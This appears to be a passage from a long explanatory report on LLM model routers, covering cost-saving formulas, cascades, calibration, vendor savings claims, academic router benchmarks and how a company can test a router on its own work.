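This works only if, on easy requests, models differ much more in price than in quality. *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) gives some evidence from RouterBench, a collection of test questions with answers from 11 models. For 53% of the questions, the cheapest of the highest-scoring models had fewer than 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That figure probably overstates how often a small model is good enough, because about three-quarters of the questions were multiple choice, so a cheap model sometimes guessed correctly, and because Agrawal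 and Gupta had removed the questions that every model failed.

### The problem a router solves

Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, state the aim as a problem with one goal and one limit:

minimise the average cost per request, while keeping average quality at or above a floor

Quality might be measured as the share of answers that are correct or as a grader's score. Companies often set the quality floor as a percentage of the expensive model's score, which can allow more errors than it seems to. If the expensive model is right 99% of the time, a floor of 95% of its score allows accuracy to fall to 94.05%, which raises the error rate from 1% to almost 6%.

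An obvious rule is to use the cheapest model whose predicted quality on the request passes some cutoff, but this can waste money. Say the expensive model raises the chance of a correct answer from 79% to 80% on half of the requests, and from 81% to 100% on the other half. A cutoff of 80% sends the first half to the expensive model, for a gain of one percentage point, and leaves the second half with the cheap one, which gives up 19 points. A better rule ranks requests by

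gain in quality ÷ extra cost

and sends those at the top of the ranking to the expensive model until average quality reaches the floor. The right cutoff therefore changes whenever prices do, even if the models stay the same.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

The simplest routers follow fixed, hand-written rules, such as sending long prompts or prompts containing code to a stronger model. These rules are cheap and easy to inspect, but length is a poor guide to difficulty. As Elbakoury and colleagues point out, "Is this contract valid?" is four words long and may need legal expertise, while pulling every email address out of a long document is easy. In the *Auto Routing Benchmark*, which the gateway maker LiteLLM ran on its own routers, a rule-based difficulty score was barely better than chance at predicting when the cheap model would be good enough.

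Rules work better for tasks where mistakes would be serious. For example, a company can send every medical or legal question to its strongest model, even if the question looks simple.

A trained classifier learns from results. The company sends the same prompts to every model, grades the answers, and trains a small model to predict how well each one would do on a new prompt. Agrawal and Gupta's router, LLMRank, looks at features such as the type of task, the knowledge it needs and the expected format of the answer. For each available model it then predicts

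quality − λ × cost

and chooses the model with the highest result. The number λ (lambda) sets how much quality the company will give up to save a dollar. At zero, the router ignores price.

A model may answer the same prompt correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so the data used to train a router should include several graded answers per prompt from each model. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, a small model succeeds on a prompt 60% of the time and a medium one 90%, and the company wants at least 85%. If the company grades one answer from each and picks the cheaper model whenever that model succeeds, it will label the small model as the right choice 60% of the time. The router will then learn to use a model that falls well short of the target.

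Some routers compare each new prompt with labelled examples. This is a good way to recognise topics, since "why did you charge me twice" and "I see a duplicate payment" describe the same problem. But two billing questions can differ greatly in difficulty, so each example also needs a label showing whether the cheap model answered it well.

The third approach is to ask a cheap language model to rate the request as easy, medium or hard, or to pick a model from a list. This needs no training data. Hunter Bown of Arcee AI uses the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash for this, according to 潘's article *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. At the illustrative prices that Elbakoury and colleagues use, each decision costs $0.000066, compared with $0.0006 for an answer from a small model and $0.015 for one from a leading model.

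Users can manipulate this kind of router because it reads what they write. Someone who wants the expensive model can write that the problem is extremely hard. Elbakoury and colleagues recommend relying on information the company controls, such as which application sent the request.

### OpenRouter's dial

OpenRouter sells access to models from many providers through a single service. In June 2026, its *Auto Router* used software from the start-up Not Diamond to analyse each prompt. Customers could set a dial from 0, where the router picked the most capable model regardless of cost, to 10, where it picked the cheapest. The default was 7.

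Much like λ, the dial sets how much quality to trade for savings. It doesn't set a minimum quality, so a customer who chooses 7 still has to find out how many answers will be wrong. 潘 reports that the router chose Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheap Google model, about a third of the time, and OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5 about 10% of the time. Those shares depend on both how customers set the dial and how hard their requests were.

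In August, OpenRouter replaced the dial with five cost tiers, from "low" to "max", though it still accepts the old setting. OpenRouter's *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market* explains that the new router sorted each prompt into one of about 30 types of task. It then ranked models by how much customers had spent on them for that type over the past week, and chose from those in the customer's tier. Spending is a rough guide to quality, because a model that costs ten times as much as another for the same amount of work gets ten times the weight, and customers may stay with a model out of habit.

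By December the method had changed again. A fast model now rates each request, and OpenRouter weighs that rating against current prices, benchmark results and the state of the cache. A company that used the service throughout would have had three routers in six months, so it would struggle to tell whether its bill changed because of its own work or because of OpenRouter's redesigns.

### ChatGPT's router

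The best-known router appeared in ChatGPT in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* says the router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router on measured correctness, which answers users preferred, and when users switched models themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that many users complained the new system performed worse than they expected, and that many blamed the router.

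The router also raised OpenAI's costs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. A router saves money only if people would otherwise have used a more expensive model, and most ChatGPT users had been using a cheap one. According to an unnamed source, slower answers also reduced ChatGPT's daily users. A router that minimises only cost does not account for waiting time.

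OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) report that the company removed automatic switching to reasoning for users on its free and cheapest paid plans in December 2025, and for Plus and Pro users in September 2026. These users now choose for themselves whether to use reasoning, although ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons.

### How much a router can save

Take two models, and let r be the cost of a request to the expensive one divided by the cost of the same request to the cheap one. If the cheap model costs 1 per request, the expensive one costs r. A router that sends a share f of requests to the expensive model then spends an average of fr + (1 − f). Without the router, every request costs r. The bill therefore falls by a factor of

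R = r ÷ (fr + 1 − f)

With r = 25 and f = 0.05, the average cost is 1.25 + 0.95 = 2.2, and the bill falls about 11-fold (25 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 11.4).

| Share sent to the expensive model | r = 5 | r = 25 | r = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 4.6-fold | 16.9-fold | 33.6-fold |
| 5% | 4.2-fold | 11.4-fold | 16.8-fold |
| 10% | 3.6-fold | 7.4-fold | 9.2-fold |
| 20% | 2.8-fold | 4.3-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 50% | 1.7-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.0-fold |

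This is Amdahl's law applied to money instead of time. The saving is at most r, even if very few requests need the expensive model, and at most 1 ÷ f, no matter how cheap the other model is.

A buyer can use the same formula to test an advertised saving. To cut the bill R-fold, the router can send at most this share of requests to the expensive model:

f = (r − R) ÷ (R × (r − 1))

If the leading model costs r = 25 times as much as the cheap one, spending falls tenfold, compared with using the leading model for everything, when the leading model handles 15 ÷ 240, or about 6%, of the work. If r is below 10, a tenfold saving is impossible. Gergely puts the price gap between a cheap model and a leading one at 10 to 20 times, but the gap between one company's models can be much smaller. GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices are four times those of GPT-6.2 Sol, so a router choosing between these two could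 save at most about fourfold if both used the same number of tokens.

r should be calculated from the measured cost per request, not from list prices, because models may differ in how much hidden reasoning they do. LiteLLM tested three of Google's Gemini models. List prices suggested that the strongest would cost 8 times as much as the cheapest, but it cost 37 times as much because the cheapest did no hidden reasoning. The strongest model's output price was 4 times the middle model's, but its total cost was only 2.7 times as high because the middle model reasoned at length.

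### When the hard requests are long

The formula assumes that the requests sent to each model are of similar length. Hard requests are often longer, and their cost stays on the bill with or without a router. If requests sent to the expensive model use t times as many tokens as the others, the saving becomes

R = (1 − f + ft) ÷ ((1 − f) ÷ r + ft)

With r = 25 and f = 0.02, the simple formula predicts a 17-fold saving. Elbakoury and colleagues work out what happens if those 2% of requests use 100 times as many tokens as the rest:

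R = (0.98 + 2) ÷ (0.0392 + 2) ≈ 1.46

The hard requests are only 2% of the total, but they would account for 2 ÷ 2.98, or about 67%, of the bill if everything went to the expensive model. The router can reduce only the other 33%. The simple formula gives the same answer when f is 67%, so f should be the hard requests' share of spending, not their share of requests.

A factor of 100 is extreme for a chatbot but plausible for a company that sends both short questions and long agent jobs through the same gateway. The saving shrinks well before that point, to about 4.9-fold at t = 10.

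### Calibration and discrimination

A router also has to pick which requests to send to the expensive model. Suppose the cheap model is right 90% of the time and the expensive one 99%, and the company wants 98%. If the router estimates that the cheap model has a 90% chance of success on every request, its estimates are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the cheap model succeeds. But the router lacks discrimination, the ability to tell easy requests from hard ones, so it can't use these estimates to decide which requests need the expensive model.

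Such a router can only split the requests at random. To reach the floor, it needs

0.90 × (1 − f) + 0.99 × f = 0.98

which gives f = 0.08 ÷ 0.09, or about 89%. With r = 25, the bill falls only 1.12-fold.

An oracle router, a hypothetical router that always knows the best model in advance, would do far better on the same requests. If the cheap model answers 900 of 1,000 requests correctly, and the expensive model answers those 900 and 90 others correctly, the oracle can reach 980 correct answers by sending only 80 requests to the expensive model. This gives a saving of about 8.6-fold, so almost all of the potential saving depends on discrimination, the ability to tell which requests need the expensive model.

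A company can measure a router's discrimination by comparing its answers with those from a random split that sends the same share of requests to each model. If the router's answers are no better, its choices add nothing, even if the bill has fallen. When Elbakoury and colleagues ran this test on 2,500 maths questions, a trained router got 96.28% right and a random split at the same cost got 96.32%. Neither model made many mistakes on these questions, so a router could gain little.

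A router's mistakes are harder to notice when it is too cautious than when it is not cautious enough. If it sends easy requests to the expensive model, the quality figures still look good, and the company will see the waste only by checking what share of requests goes to each model.

### When a cascade pays

A cascade avoids having to predict difficulty. It tries the cheap model first, checks the answer, and passes the request to the expensive model only if the answer fails. The company pays for the cheap model and the check every time:

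cost of a cascade = cheap model + check + (share passed on × expensive model)

This is less than the cost of using the expensive model for everything exactly when

share passed on < 1 − (cheap model + check) ÷ expensive model

The cost of the check can be decisive. The table uses the prices from Elbakoury and colleagues' example, $0.0006 for the cheap model and $0.015 for the expensive one.

| Cost of each check | The cascade pays if it passes on less than | Change in cost if it passes on 10% |
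| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.00003 (a simple automatic test) | 95.8% | 7.0-fold saving |
| $0.0006 (another call to the cheap model) | 92% | 5.6-fold saving |
| $0.006 (a medium model as judge) | 56% | 1.9-fold saving |
| $0.015 (the expensive model as judge) | Never pays | 14% more expensive |

If a person has to check the answer, the cascade will almost never pay, unless that person would have reviewed it anyway.

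Elbakoury and colleagues tested a cascade on 1,319 school maths problems. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, answered each problem and then rated its confidence in a separate call. GPT-6.1 Sol then answered the problems on which Luna's confidence was low. The cascade got 97.95% right, against 97.88% for Sol alone, and Sol alone cost 2.19 times as much. Leaving out the cost of the confidence checks would have raised that ratio to 2.70. Each of these problems has a single correct answer, so the result may not carry over to work such as drafting a proposal.

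A cascade's quality depends on how many wrong answers get past the check. A program can confirm that data taken from an invoice include a valid date, an account number and a total, but the account number may still be wrong. In another test, with small open models, one check accepted answers with a confidence score of at least 90 out of 100, and about 81% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A check that compared answers with the source text accepted only 27% of answers, all of them correct.

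The expensive model may also do worse than its average, because it is given only the requests that were hard for the cheap one. Sol got 94.1% of the maths problems passed on to it right, compared with 97.9% of all the problems.

When deciding whether to pass a request on to a more expensive model, the company should ignore what it has already spent. If the cheap model costs 50 cents, the expensive one costs $1 and a better answer is worth an extra 70 cents, the expensive model is the better choice at the start because it costs only 50 cents more. Once the cheap model has answered, calling the expensive one costs another $1, which is more than the improvement is worth.

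With three or more models, the company has to compare the costs of whole chains. In one of Elbakoury and colleagues' examples, the models cost 1, 2 and 100 per request. Including the first model lowers the average cost even though it settles only 10% of requests, because the second model's check would wrongly reject those same requests and pass them to the third. The average cost is 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12.8 with the first model and 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 22 without it.

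### Agents and long sessions

The first instruction given to an agent is often a poor guide to how hard the job will be. "Fix the login bug" might mean correcting one typo or rewriting how the product stores passwords, and nobody can tell which until the agent has read the code. 潘 reports that Shriyash Upadhyay, founder of the routing company Martian, says even sophisticated routers find it hard to predict the best model from the first prompt.

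Giving the router more of the conversation may help. When LiteLLM showed a router the last three user messages instead of one, agent tasks solved rose from 14 to 16 out of 21, and the cost rose from $12.86 to $18.58. Two extra tasks could easily be due to chance.

Small differences in quality also matter more in a long task, because later steps build on earlier ones. If an agent takes 50 steps and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it will finish about 95% of tasks without an error. At 99% per step, that falls to about 60%. Agents can catch some of their own mistakes by running tests, so the real gap is probably smaller. But a router that judges each step separately would measure a difference of less than one percentage point and choose the cheap model. Switching to a stronger model later may not fix the errors, because that model starts from work that includes any faulty edits the cheap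 one made.

Switching also forfeits cached text. Each model has its own cache, so the new model has to process and store the whole conversation again. In the long coding sessions described earlier, an agent was rereading about 372,000 tokens at each step by the end. Astra can reread them for about 15 cents. Moving to the cheaper Sol means storing them all first, which costs 93 cents, and only after that does each step cost less than 4 cents. Counting only this old text, the number of steps needed to break even is

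(cheap model's write price − its read price) ÷ (expensive model's read price − cheap model's read price)

For Astra and Sol, the switch takes (2.50 − 0.10) ÷ (0.40 − 0.10) = 8 steps to repay its cost. Sol's cheaper output would shorten this a little. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 charge the same for cache reads, so moving from Opus to Sonnet saves nothing on cached text, and only Sonnet's lower prices for output and new input can repay the cost of the switch.

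Cached text hardly matters in an ordinary chat. LiteLLM found that the reusable text at the start of a request was typically about 1,700 tokens in general chat and about 190,000 in its own agent traffic. Storing 1,700 tokens again on Sol costs less than half a cent.

A router for agents has to balance the cost of switching against the risk of staying with the wrong model. Some, such as Factory Router, choose a model once per session, which protects the cache but bases the choice on the first message. The latest version of OpenRouter's Auto Router keeps the same model while the work is going well, and changes the model or its reasoning effort when the agent gets stuck. LiteLLM similarly moves an agent to a stronger model when the agent keeps retrying the same step. Cognition, the maker of Devin, gives simpler tasks to a separate "sidekick" agent. If the sidekick needs only a small part of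 the conversation, a company can use a cheap model for it without moving the main session's cached text.

### Failures that an average hides

A router can meet its quality floor while failing one group of requests completely. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, the expensive model is always right, and the cheap one is right on everything except questions about how medicines interact, which make up 1% of requests. If a company's floor is 99%, the router can send every request to the cheap model and get all of those questions wrong.

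Requests in less common languages face a similar risk. A classifier trained on few examples in a language is more likely to misjudge how hard a request is, and the cheap model may also be weaker in that language. Because there are few such requests, their failures barely change the average.

A company can instead set a separate floor for each group, or always send a group's requests to the strongest model. In the medicines example, protecting 1% of requests this way reduces the saving from 25-fold to about 20-fold, a small loss in return for correct answers. Separate floors can still hide failures within a group, so the company has to choose the groups carefully.

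A company that checks answers at random may miss a problem that affects only a small group of requests. If the group makes up 1% of requests, a random sample of 200 answers will contain only two from it on average, and there is a 13% chance that the sample will contain none. Checking a fixed number of answers from each group is more reliable, but the company can do that only for groups it has thought to look for.

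## Whether choosing a model per task saves what is claimed

Companies that sell or use routers report savings of 27% to 97%. Some of these figures describe a whole AI bill, some a single task and some a benchmark, so they can't be compared directly. Independent tests are less encouraging. In the largest, several routers, including one commercial product, did not reliably outperform the best single model.

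### What the vendors compared

Ramp, the payments company, also sells a router, which it says cuts AI costs by 40% on average. Its product page doesn't list the models customers used before. A chart there is labelled "40% lower", but the figures behind it fall only from 100 to 70, while the share of "flexible" routing rises from 1% to 73%. If flexible requests are ones that can wait, like those in OpenAI's half-price service, part of the saving comes from accepting slower answers. Ramp also quotes a customer whose model costs fell by 92%, but a vendor naturally quotes its most successful customers.

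潘 also reports that the software company Palantir cut the computing cost of one task by 97% by moving it from GPT-5.1 to the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. The total bill may fall only slightly, according to 潘, because if the task made up 5% of AI spending, the bill would fall by less than 5%. 潘 also says that once a company knows a small model can do a task, it can make that model the default and doesn't need a router to choose it each time.

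McCarthy Building, a construction company, used Palantir's routing tool, Evolve, and needed 60% fewer tokens in a quarter than a year earlier. The amount of work may have changed over that year, and moving a task to another model mainly changes the price of each token, not the number used. Evolve also rewrites prompts and blocks duplicate requests, which probably explains much of the fall.

Cognition says its router matched the score of Anthropic's Fable 5 on a coding benchmark for 35% less. This comparison is more informative than the other two because it holds quality constant, at least on the benchmark. Customers' code may differ from the benchmark's, and a newer model might now reach the same score for less without a router.

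Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, announced its own router in September. Its *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a classifier that weighs the expected quality of an answer against its token cost. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that in Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and had a success rate ten percentage points lower.

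| Claim | Compared with | Effect on quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ramp: 40% lower cost on average | Not stated | Not stated |
| Palantir: 97% lower cost | The same task on GPT-5.1 | Not stated |
| McCarthy: 60% fewer tokens | The same quarter a year earlier | Same output, according to the report |
| Cognition: 35% lower cost | Fable 5 | Same score on one benchmark |
| Cloudflare: about 67% lower cost | Claude Opus 5.5 | Success rate ten points lower |

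*Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes the company's own AI code reviewer, whose cost per run had doubled. Cloudflare then cut the bill by 68% using caching and routing together. If it measured the 68% from the doubled cost, each run now costs 2 × 0.32 = 0.64 of the original amount, a fall of 36%. The 68% figure also doesn't show how much routing contributed. If caching had cut the cost by 60%, routing would have needed to cut the remainder by only 20%, since 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

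### How the saving depends on the test

LiteLLM, the gateway maker, has published several results for its routers, and the saving ranges from 27% to 74.5%.

| What LiteLLM tested | Saving | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 agent tasks | 27% | 16 solved, the same as Claude Opus 5 |
| 220 benchmark prompts | 40.4% | 91.8% passed, against 94.5% for Opus 5 |
| 272,876 requests from a company's staff | 51.1% | Not stated |
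| Simulated chat and developer traffic | About 65% | Not stated |
| RouterArena, 8,399 questions | 74.5% | 87.3% of Opus 5's score |

The routers had different settings, but savings also depend on the mix of work. LiteLLM notes that most requests in the simulated traffic were short, and a router saves most when it can send nearly everything to a cheap model. It can do this less often with agent tasks, which saved the least. A company that spends mainly on coding agents should therefore expect a smaller saving, nearer the top of the table than the bottom.

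The smaller tests can't rule out a large loss of quality. In LiteLLM's agent test, the router cost $14.34 and Opus 5 cost $19.74. With 21 tasks each, the margin of error on the difference in success rates is about 26 percentage points if the two sets of results are independent. Running the same tasks on both probably narrows that margin, but the router could still be noticeably worse than Opus 5.

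The saving from a router also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company would pay $10,000 a month if it used a leading model for everything, $6,000 with a router and $5,000 with a mid-priced model. The vendor can truthfully advertise a saving of 40%, but a company that already uses the mid-priced model would pay $1,000 more a month after switching to the router. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many more tasks are done correctly with the router.

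### How much a failure can cost

A router that saves money on tokens may lose money overall if it fails more often. Whether it does depends on the cost of a failure, including the time someone spends finding and correcting it:

break-even cost of a failure = saving per task ÷ increase in failure rate

Let c be the cost of a task on Opus 5.5. Cloudflare's router costs c ÷ 3, so it saves two-thirds of c per task. It also fails on ten more tasks in every hundred. The break-even cost is therefore

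(2/3 × c) ÷ 0.10 ≈ 6.7c

If a task on Opus 5.5 costs 30 cents, the router saves money only if an extra failure costs the company less than $2. Two dollars covers 80 seconds of work by an employee who costs $90 an hour, or two minutes at $60 an hour. Few people can find and fix a faulty piece of work that quickly. A mislabelled photo in an archive might cost less than $2, but a wrong answer to a customer's question about a refund probably wouldn't.

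The same calculation works for other tests. Chaos Labs, another router vendor, compared its router with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 99 tasks. Its *Task-level routing across Qwen, GLM, and Kimi* (2026) reports that the router's success rate was 81%, six percentage points lower than Kimi K3's, and that it cost 61% less. The third row uses LiteLLM's 220 prompts.

| Router and fixed model | Cost per task, fixed model | Saving per task | Extra failures per 100 tasks | Break-even cost of a failure |
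| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare and Opus 5.5 | 30 cents (assumed) | 20 cents | 10 | $2.00 |
| Chaos Labs and Kimi K3 | 41 cents | 25 cents | 6 | About $4.10 |
| LiteLLM and Opus 5 | 1.8 cents | 0.7 cents | 2.7 | 26 cents |

LiteLLM's router has the lowest break-even cost of the three because the prompts were so cheap to begin with, even though its quality loss appears to be the smallest (it kept 97.1% of Opus 5's quality). These figures are also imprecise. The difference in LiteLLM's test came to six prompts out of 220, so chance could explain all of it, or the true gap could be larger.

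Routing saves more when software can detect failures cheaply. Suppose Opus 5.5 succeeds on 80% of tasks and the router on 70%, and an automatic test catches every failure at almost no cost. If the company reruns the failed 30% on Opus, it pays an average of c ÷ 3 + 0.3c ≈ 0.63c per task, where c is the cost of a task on Opus. That is about 37% less than using Opus for everything, and the company should complete at least as many tasks. Code with good tests comes closest to this case, while contracts and market analyses are much further from it.

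When a person has to review every result, the relevant measure is cost per accepted result. With the same success rates and 30 cents for Opus, the two options cost the same when review costs $1.30 per task:

- Opus 5.5: ($0.30 + $1.30) ÷ 0.8 = $2.00
- router: ($0.10 + $1.30) ÷ 0.7 = $2.00

If review costs more than that, Opus is cheaper, because the company pays for more reviews to get each usable result.

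### Routers against one good model

A router should at least beat choosing one model and using it for everything. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods with this alternative on the same 21 datasets, which covered mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other subjects. The comparison used nearly 400,000 answers from 33 models.

Li and colleagues tested cost using 13 leading models at widely varying prices, such as GPT-5 and Gemini Flash. Several routers, including OpenRouter's, did not beat the single model with the highest average accuracy, and they did not reliably match its accuracy at a lower cost. The comparison slightly favours the single model, because the researchers identified the best one after seeing the results, while a company has to choose in advance. The models are now old, and OpenRouter has probably redesigned its router since the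 test.

Routing did better when the aim was accuracy. In a separate test with 20 small models of similar size, different models led in different subjects, and the leading routers benefited from this. But these routers performed almost equally well, even though some used far more elaborate methods, and they came close to a simple rule that uses the best model for each dataset.

This suggests that most of the benefit comes from recognising the broad type of work. A company may get much of it by using a short list to assign code to one model and contracts to another. Sakana AI, a Japanese laboratory, has a system that follows a similar pattern. According to 潘, it sent mostly maths questions to GPT-5.5 and science questions to Google's Gemini.

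Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis (2026), in *SeLMRoute*, tried to describe each request in more detail. Their router predicts how well each model will do from the answers to 16 questions about the request, such as how much reasoning it needs and how exact the response must be. On the small models, the router averaged 72.6% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for the best single model.

Perifanis and colleagues also tested the router on 12,446 prompts with the 13 leading models. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.66% relative to the best single model, and it rose in all five divisions of the data. A router with accuracy to spare should be able to trade some of it for lower cost, but they could not establish any saving. They chose the router's settings on one part of the data and tested them on another, as a company would have to do. A researcher who instead tries many settings on the test questions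 and reports the cheapest good one will tend to find a saving that partly reflects luck.

Some routers can distinguish easy requests from hard ones. LiteLLM compared two of its routers with a random split of requests at the same cost. The router that matches prompts by meaning did significantly better than the random split, but the one based on fixed rules did not. At a saving of about 58%, the meaning-based router got 82 of 90 exact-answer questions right, and the rule-based router got 71. So the choice of router can matter a great deal, even if the leading ones in academic tests are hard to tell apart.

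The choice of models may matter more than routing among them. Chaos Labs ran a second test, also with tasks from tau2-bench, a benchmark for agents that hold conversations and use tools. Its *Task-level routing across the GPT-5.6 model family* (2026) reports that a router choosing among three OpenAI models succeeded on 66% of 100 tasks, one point more than the strongest of the three, at 52% lower cost. But the router cost 62.5 cents per conversation, while in the company's other test Kimi K3 alone succeeded on 87% of the tasks for about 41 cents. If the two sets of tasks were equally hard, a customer would have gained far more by switching to Kimi K3 than by routing among the OpenAI models.

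Similarly, Li and colleagues found that adding more models to a router brought smaller and smaller gains, and that a few carefully chosen models could do substantially better than a large collection.

### Why an oracle saves so much more

Claims about the potential of routing are often based on a hypothetical oracle router. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks and estimated that an oracle could match the accuracy of each benchmark's top model at 85% lower cost on average. The saving ranged from 59% on a set of agentic coding tasks to 99.5% on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Most of the researchers work at Martian, which sells routers, so they have an interest in showing that routing has great potential.

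The study does correct an error that makes many oracles look too good. Suppose ten models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. No router can do better than 50%, because every choice is equally good. But if a researcher runs each model once and lets the oracle pick any that happened to be right, the oracle will succeed with probability

1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

Almost half of that score comes from luck. Fowler and colleagues ran each model ten times on every question, then estimated how much luck remained and corrected for it. Without the correction, the oracle's accuracy would have been up to 8.7% too high, and its estimated cost would have been off by as much as 88%.

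Li and colleagues had one answer from each model per question, so luck probably also explains part of the gap they found between routers and the oracle. They attribute much of the gap to questions that only a few models got right. On questions that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly, two of the leading routers chose a correct model only about 24% of the time, compared with at most 15% for random choice. Some of the correct answers the routers missed may have been lucky guesses, which no router could learn to predict.

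Even a corrected oracle uses each model's true chance of success on the exact question, which a real router has to predict from the prompt. The 85% is therefore an upper limit for those models and questions, and a company can't treat it as a forecast. Fowler and colleagues also report an 82% reduction in errors, but this requires trying models repeatedly and having a perfect judge that costs nothing.

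Real routers also waste money in a way that better predictions might not fix. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, tested routers on the RouterBench questions and found that several sent almost every question to GPT-4, the most expensive model, as their budgets grew. An oracle that chose the cheaper model whenever two did equally well used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of questions.

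On 94.7% of the test questions, models of different prices did equally well. That includes questions every model got wrong, where the cheapest model is also the best choice. The researchers looked at why routers chose the expensive model in these ties. They split the score a router gives a model into its average across all questions and an adjustment for the particular question. In three types of router, the average alone favoured the expensive model in more than 90% of ties. The adjustment alone favoured it in just under half, which is close to chance.

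These routers chose GPT-4 because it was usually better, even when the question didn't require it. Suppose a 1-cent model and a 10-cent model each have a 95% chance of success on a request. If the router slightly overestimates the expensive model's chance, the company will pay ten times as much for no gain, as long as the budget allows it. Lai, Chen and Ye propose training the router to choose the cheaper model when the expected quality is nearly equal. A company can apply the same idea by requiring a minimum predicted improvement before it uses the expensive model.

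Preferring expensive models wastes more money when models tie more often. On another benchmark, MixInstruct, which scores answers on a continuous scale, only 14.2% of questions had answers with nearly equal scores at different prices, so this preference wasted less money.

### The cost of building a router

A company that trains its own router has to pay for the training data before it saves anything. Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Should Pay for Itself*, include this cost:

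requests needed to break even = cost of training data ÷ saving per request

Every model normally answers every sample request, so sending 5,000 requests to eight models produces 40,000 answers. At 5 cents each, the answers cost $2,000. A router that saves 2 cents per request would save that much after 100,000 requests.

Grading can cost far more than the answers. If an employee who costs $60 an hour spends two minutes on each answer, grading adds $80,000, and the break-even point rises to 4.1 million requests. A company with 100,000 requests a month would take more than three years to break even, and by then it would have replaced all eight models. Automatic grading avoids most of this cost, but it works best on tasks with a clear right answer.

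A router needs much less data than companies usually collect. Lai, Bian and colleagues found that two existing methods reached 99% of their full accuracy with 30% and 60% of the data. Their own method favours trying the models whose answers to each request are likely to be most informative. With about 33–41% of the data, it kept quality competitive and broke even after roughly a tenth to a half as many requests as the quickest conventional router to do so.

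They also found that the cheapest router to run may not be the one that pays for itself soonest. Suppose spending $2,000 on data saves 2 cents per request, and spending $700 saves 1.8 cents. The smaller investment pays for itself after about 39,000 requests, the larger after 100,000. Because the extra $1,300 saves only 0.2 cents more per request, the larger investment has the higher net saving only after 650,000 requests. A company that expects to change models before then would do better to buy less data.

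A company that buys a ready-made router avoids the initial cost but may pay a fee, and the vendor's training data may not resemble the company's work. Each new model also requires some fresh data before a trained router can assign it suitable tasks.

### Routing by benchmark scores

Vendors can spend less on data by relying on public benchmarks, but two models with similar scores may produce work of very different quality. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested models on tasks from Epoch's own work. The two models in the title scored about the same on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. When Epoch graded their work by hand against the standard it expects of employees, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

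A router that measured quality by the index would treat these two models as equal and choose the cheaper one. Their list prices for input and output are the same, but cached text costs less with Fable 5.2, so the router would probably make the right choice, Fable, but only because of its price. If Anthropic had charged slightly more than OpenAI, the router would have chosen Astra, saving a few cents but losing 17 points.

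Epoch's tasks come from a single research organisation, and a bank or a hospital might find a smaller gap or the opposite order, which gives companies a further reason to test models on their own work. In *Model router in Foundry Models*, Microsoft likewise tells customers to evaluate cost and quality on their own workload. Shriyash Upadhyay, founder of the router vendor Martian, says that sophisticated routers sometimes do worse in practice than their benchmark scores suggest, 潘 reports.

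Benchmarks made up of separate questions can also miss problems that arise in long sessions. Cloudflare's classifier considers how much is at stake in each request, but InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned how well this works over a long agent session. For example, an employee might say at the start that an agent is preparing a $2 million payment and, thirty steps later, write only "yes, go ahead", which looks trivial on its own.

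RouterArena, the benchmark behind LiteLLM's largest saving, scores each router as a complete product. This is useful to buyers because they get the whole product. But each router comes with its own set of models, according to Li and colleagues, so a high score may reflect good models rather than good choices between them.

### A test on live work

To find out whether a router saves money, a company can randomly assign real tasks to the router or to one fixed model and compare the cost per accepted result. The test should also include a carefully chosen, cheaper fixed model. Otherwise the company may credit the router with a saving it could have made by changing its default model.

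Suppose such a test gives these results, with 90 seconds of review for each task at $60 an hour:

| | Leading model | Router | Cheaper default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI cost per task | $0.30 | $0.10 | $0.12 |
| Review cost per task | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Share accepted | 80% | 70% | 76% |
| Cost per accepted result | $2.25 | $2.29 | $2.13 |

The router has the lowest AI bill but the highest cost per accepted result. If the test left out the third column, the company would keep the leading model, even though the cheaper default is better than both that model and the router.

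The company should assign whole tasks to each group instead of single requests, because later steps depend on earlier ones and switching models loses the cached text. A customer's follow-up question should go to the same group as the original. Reviewers shouldn't know which group a result came from, since they may check a cheap model's work more strictly. The AI cost has to include the router's fee, any calls it makes to classify requests, and every retry. Some accepted results will turn out to be wrong, so the company needs to record corrections for a few weeks and add their cost.

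The gateway can do the random assignment. Cloudflare's *AI Gateway now gives you access to your favorite AI models* describes a service that can split traffic between models, for example half to each. The company should also keep the same version of every model and, if possible, of the router throughout the test. If a vendor changes its router halfway through, the result will average two versions of the router, one of which the company can no longer buy.

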